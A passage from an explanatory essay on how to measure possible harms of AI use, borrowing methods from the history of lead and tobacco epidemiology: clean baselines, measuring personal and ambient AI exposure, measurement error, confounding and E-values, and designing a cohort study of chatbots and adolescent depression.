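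All these losses are relative to a baseline, and for decades the accepted baseline for lead was wrong. Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the company that sold the lead additive for gasoline, was the leading American authority on lead from the 1920s to the 1960s. He found lead in workers whether or not they handled the additive, and later in Mexican villagers who lived far from industry. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a threshold, and held that anyone who claimed otherwise had to prove it. But the villagers' food and dishes also contained lead, so finding it in their bodies was not evidence that people had always carried it.

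When the geochemist Clair Patterson was calculating the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, stray lead kept contaminating his samples, and he began to ask where it came from. To find out, he needed samples from places and periods that industry had not reached. Deep seawater contained much less lead than water near the surface. In Greenland, Patterson and colleagues found that the lead in ice had increased more than 200-fold between 800 BC and the 1960s, with the sharpest rise after 1940. In 1965 Patterson estimated that the typical American's blood contained about 100 times the natural amount of lead, which meant that the levels Kehoe took as natural were only typical of people already exposed to industrial lead.

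Later estimates of the natural level vary but are all very low. Wigle and Lanphear write that 10 micrograms is about 100 times the level in preindustrial children, which implies a natural level of about 0.1. Bellinger and Bellinger write that even the recent US average, below 2 micrograms, is at least 100 times the ancestral level, which implies 0.02 or less. The lightly exposed children in the pooled cohorts, at 2.4 micrograms, had far more lead than either estimate of the natural level.

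A contaminated comparison group makes a harm look smaller than it is. Bellinger and Bellinger describe a 1972 study in which the exposed children averaged 58 micrograms and the "unexposed" children averaged 38, with some as high as 55. The two groups had similar developmental problems, so the study's author blamed poor parenting and deprivation. If the curve from the pooled cohorts holds at such high levels, the expected difference between the groups was 2.70 × ln(58 ÷ 38), or about 1.1 IQ points. Compared with children at 2.4 micrograms, the exposed group would have lost about 8.6 points, so even a flawless study of these two groups could have detected only about an eighth of the damage.

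Researchers could make better comparisons only as exposure fell. In the late 1970s, 88% of US preschool children had more than 10 micrograms, so it was difficult to study whether 10 was harmful. Once restrictions on lead in gasoline and paint took effect, enough children had lower levels for researchers to find out. Bellinger and Bellinger point out the irony that limits on lead helped produce the evidence for stricter ones.

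The current reference value has a similar weakness if anyone mistakes it for a baseline, because it can't show whether nearly all children have too much lead. The CDC sets it at the 97.5th percentile of national survey results, so it identifies the children with the most lead. If every child's lead level doubled, the reference value would eventually double too and would still flag one child in 40.

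### Applying the procedure to AI

The experience with lead suggests that researchers should settle four things before looking for a harm from AI: the outcome, the population, the comparison and the date of the last baseline unaffected by AI. For example, the suspicion that AI is making students worse at thinking is too vague to test, but a claim about their writing could be tested. The numbers below are hypothetical.

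The outcome might be the average score, out of 100, on a timed essay that students write without AI and that examiners mark without knowing which year it was written. Coursework grades would be a poor choice because AI may have written some of the coursework. Grades could rise while students' writing skill declined, much as a child exposed to lead could look healthy while losing IQ points.

The population might be all 16-year-olds in one country's schools. If the test covered only students who volunteered, a change in who volunteered could look like a change in skill. A study of only the heaviest AI users could miss a small loss spread across everyone.

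Comparing students who use AI a lot with students who hardly use it could exaggerate the harm, because weaker writers may turn to AI more. It could also hide some of the harm, because the light users may be exposed too, like the "unexposed" children of 1972. Their teachers use AI, and their classmates share what it produces. Comparing this year's students with students of the same age before AI was widespread avoids both problems, although other changes over time could confound the result.

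That comparison needs a clean baseline. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so essays from spring 2022 predate it, but the pandemic had already disrupted schooling by then. The last year unaffected by either is probably 2019. If nobody gave a suitable test that year, researchers could look for old exam scripts in an archive and have examiners mark them alongside new ones, much as Patterson used old ice to measure past lead levels.

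Suppose the average score was 60 in 2019 and is 56 in 2026. The loss is 4 points only if scores would otherwise have stayed level. If they had been falling by half a point a year since long before 2019 and would have kept falling at that rate, the baseline for 2026 is 56.5, and AI can account for at most half a point.

### Change, harm and net effect

Even if AI caused the full 4-point fall in essay scores, that would only establish a change from the baseline. A change is a harm if it leaves someone worse off by some stated standard. This was easy to show for lead, because lead does nothing useful in the body and few people would choose a lower IQ. It may be harder to show for AI, because people can lose some of a skill without losing much that matters to them. Students who type, for instance, may write more slowly by hand and be little worse off. The fall in essay scores would be a harm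 if students who can't write an argument unaided are also worse at recognizing a bad one, but that would need separate evidence.

Researchers should also decide in advance how large a loss would matter. Toxicologists do this with the benchmark dose, which *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* defines as the dose that leads to a specific known loss. They then don't have to find a safe threshold, which may not exist. On the curve from the pooled cohorts, a child loses one IQ point when their lead level rises from 2.4 to about 3.5 micrograms. Rose's argument may help researchers choose what size of loss to look for in the essays. If the scores have a standard deviation of 12, a uniform fall of 4 points is a third of a standard deviation, the same proportion as five IQ points, so it would roughly double the share of students who score below 36.

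AI also brings benefits, so researchers have to specify whether they are measuring a gross or a net effect. If letting AI write essays lowers students' unaided scores by 7 points on average, and AI feedback on their own drafts raises them by 3, the gross loss is 7 points and the net loss is 4. A school deciding which uses to allow needs the separate figure for each use, while a ministry that wants to know whether students write worse than before needs the net figure.

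Benefits are harder to handle when they affect a different outcome from the harm. The same students might score 72 when they write with AI, a gain of 12 over the old average. Subtracting the 4-point loss from this gain would make sense only if a point of assisted writing were worth as much as a point of unaided writing, and no test can settle that value judgment. Averages can also hide losses. If half the students gain 6 points and half lose 4, the average rises by 1 point even though half the students are worse off. Leaded gasoline had benefits too, since the additive made high-compression engines possible. Those benefits are relevant to whether the trade was worth making, but they did not reduce the IQ points that children lost.

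## Measuring exposure to AI

A fall in essay scores since 2019 would not show that AI was the cause, because much else changed in those years. If AI was the cause, scores should have fallen further among students, schools or countries with more exposure to it. To check this, researchers need a measure of exposure and people or groups who differ on it.

### Why exposure has to vary

Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, explained that comparing people within a population cannot reveal the effect of an exposure they all share equally. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing patients with healthy people would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Smoking would still cause most of the cases, but the studies would find only differences in susceptibility, because the sick and the healthy would smoke the same amount. Rose's real example was soft water,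 which some suspected of contributing to heart disease. Everyone's water in Scotland is soft, and death rates there had no visible relation to softness, but a fairly strong correlation appeared across the whole of the United Kingdom.

Even when exposure varies, a major cause of harm may poorly predict which individuals are harmed. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* gives figures from a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those deaths were among smokers.

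Personal use of AI still varies widely in the general population. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half use chatbots, while roughly three-quarters of people aged 65 and over never do. In some groups, however, non-users are becoming rare. By one estimate, 89% of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. A study comparing biomedical researchers who use AI with those who don't would include few non-users, and they might be unusual in other ways, such as being close to retirement. The study would instead have to compare heavy users with light ones, or the whole field with its own past or with a field that adopted AI later.

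### Personal and ambient exposure

People who never use AI may still be exposed to it, for example when an insurer uses it to decide their claims or a hospital uses it to decide how long they wait. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) therefore borrows a distinction from air pollution research. In that field, ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in shared air, and personal exposure is the amount one person takes in. For AI, personal exposure comes from a person's own use, and ambient exposure comes from use by other people or institutions. The two can overlap, as when someone chooses to scroll through health videos that an algorithm selected, so a study should measure both rather than sort people into one or the other.

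The amount of use is only part of personal exposure. A teenager who spends an hour a day with a companion chatbot has a very different exposure from a programmer who spends an hour a day correcting code with AI. Parikh and colleagues propose recording each person's access to AI, which tools they use, how much they use them, for what purpose, and how far they depend on them. They would also record the regulations that apply, the platform's rules (such as its safety filters), and the properties of the model.

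A 2025 survey of 1,163 US adults by NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, found that 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Education also affects earnings and health, so it could confound almost any comparison of users with non-users. Use for specific purposes followed a different pattern. For example, 30% of Black adults used AI for health, compared with 16% of White and 9% of Hispanic adults, although the samples for these groups were small. Overall use would therefore be a poor measure of exposure to AI health advice.

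Parikh and colleagues argue that company data alone would mislead because it covers only active users. They compare this to studying the effects of smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. Such data could show whether heavy smokers fall ill more often than light ones, but not how either group compares with people who never smoked. Parikh and colleagues also found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

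### Exposure that spreads and changes

Most methods for comparing people assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome. When it does, statisticians call the problem interference. Recommendation algorithms cause it, for example, because they learn from everyone's behavior, so one person's activity can change what others see.

Interference can hide part of a harm. Suppose using AI lowers a student's unaided essay score by 5 points, and teachers at a school respond to widespread AI use by setting less written homework, which lowers every student's score by 2 points. From a baseline of 60, users fall to 53 and non-users to 58. Comparing the two groups shows a loss of 5 points, although users have lost 7, because non-users have also lost 2. The non-users resemble the "unexposed" children in the 1972 lead study. If half the students use AI, the average loss is 4.5 points,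 and researchers could detect all of it by comparing the school with an otherwise similar one that had no AI.

AI also changes while researchers are studying it. A company can update its chatbot overnight for every user, so "daily use" may mean something different at the end of a study than at the start. Parikh and colleagues, who outline a study of chatbots and adolescent depression, list this among its main difficulties. Chatbots also adapt to their users, so two people who spend the same time on the same app may have quite different exposures.

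New products can make a measure of AI use fall as exposure rises. In the June report of its Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of exchange in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code, a product that works more independently. Someone who switched from chat to Claude Code would send fewer messages while handing over more of the work, so a study that counted messages would record a fall in exposure.

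### Surveys and company data

Researchers currently rely on four kinds of measure, and each has different gaps.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of use | Users and non-users, and their purposes | Use that people hide, forget or don't recognize as AI |
| Company usage data | What people do with one company's products, and when | Non-users, other companies' products, and most effects on users' lives |
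| Ratings of occupations | Jobs in which AI could speed up the work, even before anyone adopts it | Whether workers use AI, and any exposure outside work |
| Estimates of AI-written text | How common AI-assisted writing is, without asking anyone | Which texts AI changed, and uses of AI other than writing |

Survey results depend heavily on wording. In a survey by Gottfried and colleagues, nearly four in ten adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16% said they use chatbots that often. Both answers could be accurate, because people also encounter AI in search engines and household devices. But people understand "AI" differently. When asked what technology the term first brought to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and one in ten named robots or science fiction. Some people also don't know whether they have used AI, as with the summaries above search results,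 which six in ten said they read and another 10% were not sure about. The survey's chatbot question also changed in 2026. Earlier versions went only to people who had heard of chatbots and asked whether they had ever used one, so some of the reported rise in use since 2024 could come from the new wording.

People may also conceal their AI use. According to *Underreporting of AI use*, survey estimates can differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. The researchers asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use, and found a gap of 30 points between the two. They suspect that shame makes students underreport. But KQED, a public broadcaster, notes that students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI, or both may be true. Researchers would need records of students' actual use to distinguish between these explanations.

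Anthropic has begun to link usage records to survey answers, matching responses from about 9,700 Claude users with a sample of each person's sessions. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than the share of tasks in their occupations that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude. Anthropic suggests this is partly because the survey reached people who use AI more. The respondents don't represent the public. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions. Linking is a promising method, but independent researchers would need access to company records to use it.

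### Ratings of occupations

Researchers who study jobs often rate how much AI could help with each occupation's tasks instead of measuring individual use. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the most influential ratings in 2023, using GPT-4 to judge whether a language model could halve the time each task takes without reducing quality. A task scores 1 if the model could do so alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not. An occupation's score is a weighted average over its tasks. If workers spend 50% of their time on tasks that score 1, 30% on tasks that score 0.5 and 20% on tasks that score 0, the time-weighted score is 0.65.

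The 0.5 is a convention, and estimates of exposure depend heavily on it. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, then varied the credit for tasks that depend on additional software or the ability to interpret images. They also had seven language models produce new ratings from recent evidence about AI and working conditions. The table gives the results in millions of workers.

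| Credit for these tasks | 2023 ratings | New ratings | New ratings, fitted to Claude usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

People who agree about what AI can do could still use the 2023 ratings to count either 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on how much they count software that nobody has built yet as exposure today. That choice is a value judgment. Scores for single occupations are also unstable. Court reporters fell from 0.96 in the 2023 ratings to 0.21 in the new ones fitted to Claude usage, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

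These ratings also measure potential rather than actual contact with AI. In computing and mathematical occupations, Anthropic found that language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people were using Claude for only 33%. Anthropic therefore calculates "observed exposure", which counts a task only if it is feasible according to the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. The measure gives more weight to tasks that Claude carries out by itself. By this measure, 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have no exposure. But a zero means only that Claude's records contain too little of that work. Workers may use other AI products that these records don't cover, such as specialized legal products for lawyers.

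Agreement between the two measures would only weakly confirm either one, because one uses the other as a filter and both take their task lists from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares exposure with working conditions, acknowledges that its own measures share this source and do not cover all robotics or all software that manages workers.

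The scores in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) correlate negatively with three indices from before large language models, so a study could find that exposed workers did worse with one index and better with another. Researchers should therefore choose an index before they look at the outcomes, and report whether the result holds with a different index.

### Estimating AI-written text

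AI also leaves traces in what people publish. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Marquez et al., 2024) measured these traces in more than 14 million biomedical abstracts. It used word frequencies from 2021 and 2022 to project how often each word would have appeared in 2024 without AI, then subtracted this from how often the word did appear. The method is based on studies of excess mortality, which use earlier years to project how many people would have died without the COVID-19 pandemic and subtract this from the number who did die.

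In 2024, the word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "potential" in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts. Almost all the excess words that year were stylistic, whereas the pandemic had increased the use of words about its subject, such as "respiratory". Kobak and colleagues combined many of the stylistic words to estimate that language models had processed at least 10% of 2024 abstracts. The true share was probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words.

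Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method so that it estimates the share itself and not only a minimum. In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The excess is 17 points, but a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway, so AI could have added it only to the other 67%. If every abstract that AI edited contained the word, AI must have edited 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of them. If some edited abstracts lacked it, the share must be higher. In general:

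share edited by AI ≥ (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected)

Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for the group of words that gives the highest minimum. With such a group, nearly every paper contains at least one of the words, so the minimum should be close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within 2 percentage points of the right answer. Applied to about 1.2 million open-access papers, it gave these estimates:

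| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper with one edited paragraph counts the same as a paper written entirely by AI, so the 89% does not measure how much scientific writing AI does. In passages of equal length, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The method estimates only totals, so it is better suited to comparing journals or fields than individual authors.

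The main weakness of these estimates is the baseline, which has become less reliable each year since 2022. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) presents evidence that words such as "delve" are entering spontaneous speech. The estimates are too high if people now also write these words without AI, and too low if people who use AI delete them to avoid suspicion. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing. Their figures broadly agree with surveys, including one in which over 70% of researchers said in mid-2025 that they used AI to help them write.

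Comparisons between countries are less reliable. The estimate for 2025 was 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom. Some of that gap may be real, since AI is especially useful to people writing in a second language. But Kobak and colleagues suggest that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing the telltale words, which would make the method underestimate their use of AI.

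### What measurement error does to a result

Random error in a measure of exposure usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. How much smaller depends on the measure's reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured exposure that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true exposure ÷ variance of measured exposure

observed slope = true slope × reliability

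The slope is the change in the outcome for each unit of exposure. Suppose each weekly hour of AI use lowers a student's essay score by 0.8 points, and half the variation in reported hours is random error (a reliability of 0.5). Many students who report 8 hours more than average have overestimated, so the group's true use averages only 4 hours above the mean. Their scores are therefore 3.2 points lower on average (4 × 0.8). Dividing this difference by the 8 reported hours gives an estimated loss of 0.4 points per hour, half the true effect.

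Researchers who know the reliability, perhaps from comparing some students' answers with their usage records, can divide the observed slope by it to recover the true slope of 0.8. This correction doesn't restore the lost precision, so at a reliability of 0.5, a study needs about twice as many people to detect a small effect.

Yes-or-no questions can measure exposure less accurately when nearly everyone uses AI. If 90 out of 100 students use it and 30 of those users deny it, only 10 of the 40 students who claim not to use it are real non-users. A true difference of 4 points between users and non-users would then appear as 1 point, assuming that the users who deny using AI are otherwise like those who admit it.

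Measurement error can shrink an estimated effect, inflate it, or create one where none exists, so a small estimate doesn't prove that the true effect is larger. If everyone reports half the hours they use AI, the estimated effect per reported hour is twice the true effect per hour. If strong writers hide their use more than weak writers do, AI will look harmful even if it has no effect. Error in measuring a confounder can bias the result in either direction, because adjusting for a poor measure removes only part of the confounding. Ernhart raised this objection to the lead studies.

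Occupational ratings introduce another kind of error because they give every worker in an occupation the same score. If that score is the true average for the occupation, and individual workers differ from it for unrelated reasons, the estimated slope is less precise but still about right. If the score itself is wrong, as it must be for court reporters in at least one of the two sets of ratings, the slope may be wrong too.

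### Questions that existing surveys could add

A long-running survey that already measures skills, earnings or health has an advantage over any new study, since it has data from before AI was widespread. It could begin measuring exposure with seven questions:

1. In the past seven days, on how many days did you use an AI chatbot or assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and for about how long on a typical day?
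2. Which products did you use most?
3. Did you use them for work, study, health, news, emotional support or something else?
4. For your most common purpose, does AI usually do most of the task or help with parts of it, and how hard would the task be without AI?
5. In what month and year did you start using AI at least once a week?
6. Of every ten people you work or study with, about how many use AI every week?
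7. In the past seven days, did you read an AI summary above your search results, and does your employer or school use AI to assign or assess your work? (Yes, no or not sure for each.)

The answer to the second question, together with the interview date, gives a rough idea of which model the person was using. The sixth question measures ambient exposure and offers a partial check on underreporting. But people can't report AI they never notice, so the survey should also record their employer or school, if they agree, so that researchers can add information about the AI used there. Researchers could estimate how reliable the answers are by asking a few hundred participants for permission to compare their answers with their usage records.

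The survey's wording should stay the same from year to year. When new products make a change unavoidable, researchers can ask a random half of participants the old question and the rest the new one, to measure how much of any shift comes from the wording. The survey should start soon, because few people will remember in 2030 how they used AI in 2026, and AI use leaves no deposit in the body like the lead Needleman measured in children's baby teeth.

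## Cohort studies, with tobacco as the example

Once researchers can measure who uses AI and how much, they can follow those people over time and compare what happens to heavy and light users. Such cohort studies did much to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, which no single case could prove.

### A comparison in London hospitals

In England and Wales, deaths attributed to lung cancer rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Better diagnosis probably explained only part of the rise, so Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill looked for another cause. Both men smoked at the time, and Doll (2000) recalls in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* that he suspected car exhaust or the tar on new roads.

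*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) compared 709 patients with lung cancer to 709 with other diseases. Doll and Hill matched each pair by sex and age and usually took both patients from the same hospital. This was a case-control study, which starts with people who already have the outcome and looks back at their exposure. The design suits rare diseases because researchers don't have to wait for healthy people to fall ill.

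| | Lung cancer patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked regularly | 2 of 649 (0.3%) | 27 of 649 (4.2%) |
| Women who had never smoked regularly | 19 of 60 (31.7%) | 32 of 60 (53.3%) |
| Male smokers who smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

There were about 324 smokers for every non-smoker among the men with lung cancer, compared with 23 among the other men. Dividing 324 by 23 gives an odds ratio of about 14, which is close to the relative risk when a disease is rare. The difference in the first row looks small because nearly all the men smoked. The estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers.

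The interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer, so they might have questioned those patients harder about smoking. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. These patients' recorded smoking habits resembled those of the other patients without lung cancer, so the interviewers' expectations could not explain the result.

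Doll and Hill also considered whether the disease might lead people to smoke, but the patients had taken up smoking before their symptoms began. They couldn't think of a common cause that would produce both the habit and, decades later, the cancer. They concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing the disease. Patients with lung cancer were slightly less likely than the others to say they inhaled, which didn't fit this conclusion.

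The comparison group included patients with heart disease and chronic bronchitis, which smoking also causes, so it contained too many smokers and made the risk look smaller. Nobody recognized this flaw at the time. Most of the senior doctors and cancer researchers who advised the Ministry of Health did not accept that smoking was the cause, and they recommended against publicity for fear of scaring people.

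### Fifty years of British doctors

Doll and Hill decided they needed a different type of evidence. In October 1951 they sent a short questionnaire about smoking to 59,600 doctors, according to *The British Doctors' Study (1951–2001)*, an encyclopedia article. About two-thirds replied, including 34,440 men whose answers were complete enough to use. Doctors were easy to follow because they had to stay on the medical register to practice, and officials notified the researchers when one died.

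Within two and a half years, enough doctors had died of lung cancer to show that the deaths occurred mostly among cigarette smokers, especially the heaviest. The researchers sent further questionnaires to record changes in smoking. By the 20-year report, *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll and Peto, 1976), they had recorded 10,072 deaths and lost track of only 103 men.

*Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reported the results after 50 years. Among men who continued to smoke cigarettes, 218 had died of lung cancer, compared with the 13.7 expected if they had died of it at the same rate as non-smokers of their age. Their relative risk was therefore 15.9, with about 204 excess deaths.

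Unlike the hospital comparison, the cohort study recorded the doctors' smoking before they developed cancer, so a diagnosis could not influence their answers. The researchers could also calculate death rates directly and look at any cause of death, whereas the hospital study had started from one disease. They found that smoking was also related to heart disease and chronic bronchitis, which they had not expected. Lung cancer accounted for less than half of the excess deaths among smokers.

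Repeated questionnaires let researchers study what happened when people stopped smoking. Among men born between 1900 and 1930, those who continued to smoke died about 10 years younger on average than those who had never smoked. Stopping at 60 gained about three years of life, stopping at 50 gained about six, and stopping at 30 gained nearly all 10.

Other cohorts gave similar results. The American Cancer Society followed 187,783 men. In *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article for *The Nation*, the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld reported that the study found about 127 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 among smokers and 13 among non-smokers, a relative risk of about 10. Doll writes that the study's senior author told him its purpose was to disprove the link between smoking and lung cancer.

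According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, the US Surgeon General's committee could draw on seven cohorts by 1964, with relative risks from 4.9 to 20.2. The committee dismissed two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no excess deaths. Both studies compared tobacco workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and neither recorded which workers smoked.

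### Fisher's objection and Cornfield's reply

Researchers in a cohort study don't decide who smokes, so smokers may differ from non-smokers in other ways. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, used this problem as the basis of the best-known objection to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he suggested that genes might influence both the desire to smoke and the risk of lung cancer, or that an early stage of the disease might make people want to smoke. He argued that the higher risk among heavy smokers was not independent confirmation, because any theory that explained the link between smoking and lung cancer would probably explain this too.

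The next year, Fisher reported that identical twins in Germany were more alike in their smoking habits than fraternal twins. This was evidence that genes affect smoking, but Fisher's argument also required the same genes to have a large effect on lung cancer.

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, calculated how strong such a confounder would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene, then:

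smokers' relative risk = (1 + (r − 1) × p₁) ÷ (1 + (r − 1) × p₀)

However large r is, the result can't exceed p₁ ÷ p₀. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nine times is enough only if people without the gene hardly ever get the disease. If 45% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by 20, smokers' relative risk would be only 4.9. If more than about 11% of non-smokers carried the gene, it couldn't explain a ninefold risk, because more than 100% of smokers would have to carry it.

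Heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them. As Zwahlen (2009) explains in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that nobody had suggested a plausible candidate. The calculation can't prove that none exists, but it meant critics had to name a factor strong enough to explain the difference in risk.

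Other evidence counted against Fisher's theory. Genes don't change fast enough to explain a fifteenfold rise in deaths within 25 years, and *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the theory's rejection in the 1950s to data on such trends. Fisher had replied that the rise over time and the difference between smokers and non-smokers might have separate causes. This was logically possible, but it meant his theory didn't explain the rise.

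Between 1951 and 1971 the doctors' average consumption fell from 9.1 to 3.6 cigarettes a day, much faster than in the general population. Lung cancer became relatively less common among them, but other cancers did not. Quitting doesn't change anyone's genes, so if Fisher's genetic explanation were right, it should not have lowered the rate for the group as a whole, even if the doctors who quit were genetically different from those who didn't.

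*Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) also examined 638 deaths from types of cancer with little consistent evidence of a link to smoking. Taken together, these deaths were clearly unrelated to smoking. If smokers were generally more susceptible to cancer, they should have had more of these deaths. A 1996 study tested Fisher's theory directly by comparing identical twins of whom only one smoked, and found more lung cancer among the twins who smoked.

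### The E-value and modest effects

Cornfield's argument has a modern form called the E-value, which the statisticians Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It gives the smallest strength that an unmeasured confounder would need, in its links to both exposure and outcome, to explain an association completely. If a confounder is x times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk of the outcome by x, the highest relative risk it can produce is x² ÷ (2x − 1). Setting this equal to the observed relative risk (RR) and solving for x gives:

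E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

| Observed relative risk | Calculation | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 + √90 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 2 + √2 | 3.4 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 + √0.3125 | 1.8 |

For a relative risk of 10, Cornfield's minimum of 10 is enough for one link only if the other can be unlimited. If both links are equally strong, each must be at least 19.5. Some researchers use a looser rule. *The impossible confounder* (2025), about COVID-19 vaccines, requires only that the two strengths multiply to at least the observed relative risk. A confounder that is three times as common among the exposed and triples the risk would meet this requirement for a relative risk of 9, although it could produce at most 1.8. The looser rule can therefore rule out weak confounders, but it can't show that the remaining ones are strong enough to explain the observed risk.

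AI may well raise risks by a factor closer to 1.25 than to 10, and other differences between the groups being compared can much more easily explain an increase that small. Suppose 40% of teenagers who use chatbots heavily were lonely before they started, compared with 20% of other teenagers, and loneliness triples the risk of depression. The heavy users would then have 1.29 times the risk of depression even if chatbots had no effect. Loneliness is an obvious possible explanation, and researchers can measure it, unlike the extraordinary gene that Fisher had to imagine.

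Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If the interval around 1.25 starts at 1.05, a confounder associated with both the exposure and the outcome by risk ratios of only 1.3 could move the interval to include no effect. A low E-value doesn't show that such a confounder exists, and bad measurement or selective dropout could still bias the result even if the E-value is high.

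An exposure that raises a risk only modestly in relative terms can still cause a lot of harm if the outcome is common. Smoking raised the risk of death from heart disease by a much smaller proportion than the risk of death from lung cancer. But heart disease accounted for about a quarter of the excess deaths among the doctors who smoked, about as many as lung cancer and chronic obstructive lung disease combined.

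### Designing a cohort of chatbot users

For their proposed study of chatbots and adolescent depression, Parikh and colleagues make these choices:

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Eligibility | Aged 13 to 17, with no previous diagnosis of depression |
| Exposure | Chatbot use over 12 months, from participants' own reports and logs of app use |
| Outcome | A new depressive episode, meaning a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire (the PHQ-A) or a clinical diagnosis |
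| Confounders | Earlier mental health, socioeconomic status, social media use and relationships with peers |

The eligibility rule would admit teenagers who are already depressed but have never seen a doctor about it. Everyone should therefore complete the PHQ-A when they join, and researchers should exclude anyone who scores 11 or more. Recruiting teenagers who have only just started using chatbots would also help. Those who have used them for two years without becoming depressed may be unusually resilient, and a study that began with them would miss anyone chatbots had already harmed.

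Participants could answer follow-up questions every three months for two years. Their chatbot use will change during that time, so researchers should record it for each three-month period rather than label each person a heavy or light user at the start.

Confounders also change over time, and the exposure may cause some of those changes. A lonely teenager may start talking to a chatbot, see friends less often as a result, and become lonelier. If researchers ignore the later loneliness, they may mistake its effect on further chatbot use for an effect of the chatbot. If they adjust for it in the usual way, their estimate may leave out part of the harm they are trying to measure.

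One solution, a marginal structural model, gives participants different weights. Suppose 80 of 100 lonely teenagers use a chatbot heavily in the next period and 20 don't. Counting each heavy user 1.25 times and each of the other 20 five times gives both groups a total weight of 100. Doing the same for teenagers who aren't lonely makes loneliness equally common among heavy and light users. Researchers repeat this for every period, using only information from before that period. The method can't correct for factors they didn't measure.

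### Reverse causation, dropout and self-selection

Excluding depressed teenagers at the start doesn't eliminate reverse causation, where the outcome affects the exposure. A teenager's mood may decline for weeks before an episode, and the decline may lead to more chatbot use. Similarly, the doctors who stopped smoking between the ages of 55 and 64 had a slightly higher death rate at those ages than those who continued, because some had stopped after falling ill.

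A partial remedy is to compare each episode with chatbot use at least three months earlier. If the association disappears, reverse causation is a likely explanation, although this comparison would also miss a real effect that acts within weeks. Researchers could tell the two apart by measuring mood and use every few days in a smaller group.

Dropout can reverse a result if depressed heavy users are more likely to leave than other participants. Suppose 60 of 1,000 heavy users and 50 of 1,000 light users become depressed, a relative risk of 1.2. If half of the depressed heavy users drop out, along with a tenth of everyone else, the researchers will see 30 cases among 876 heavy users (3.4%) and 45 among 900 light users (5%). Heavy chatbot use would then appear to protect against depression. Doll and Hill largely avoided this problem because they could use death certificates to find out what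 had happened to doctors who stopped answering questionnaires. An AI cohort could ask participants at the start for permission to consult their medical records, though these would miss undiagnosed depression.

People also choose whether to join a study. The statistician Joseph Berkson suggested that unusually healthy non-smokers might have joined the smoking cohorts, which would make smokers look worse. Cornfield and colleagues replied that such a difference should fade over time, whereas the association between smoking and lung cancer grew stronger. Researchers could run the same check on an AI cohort, but the result would be harder to interpret because the chatbots would also change.

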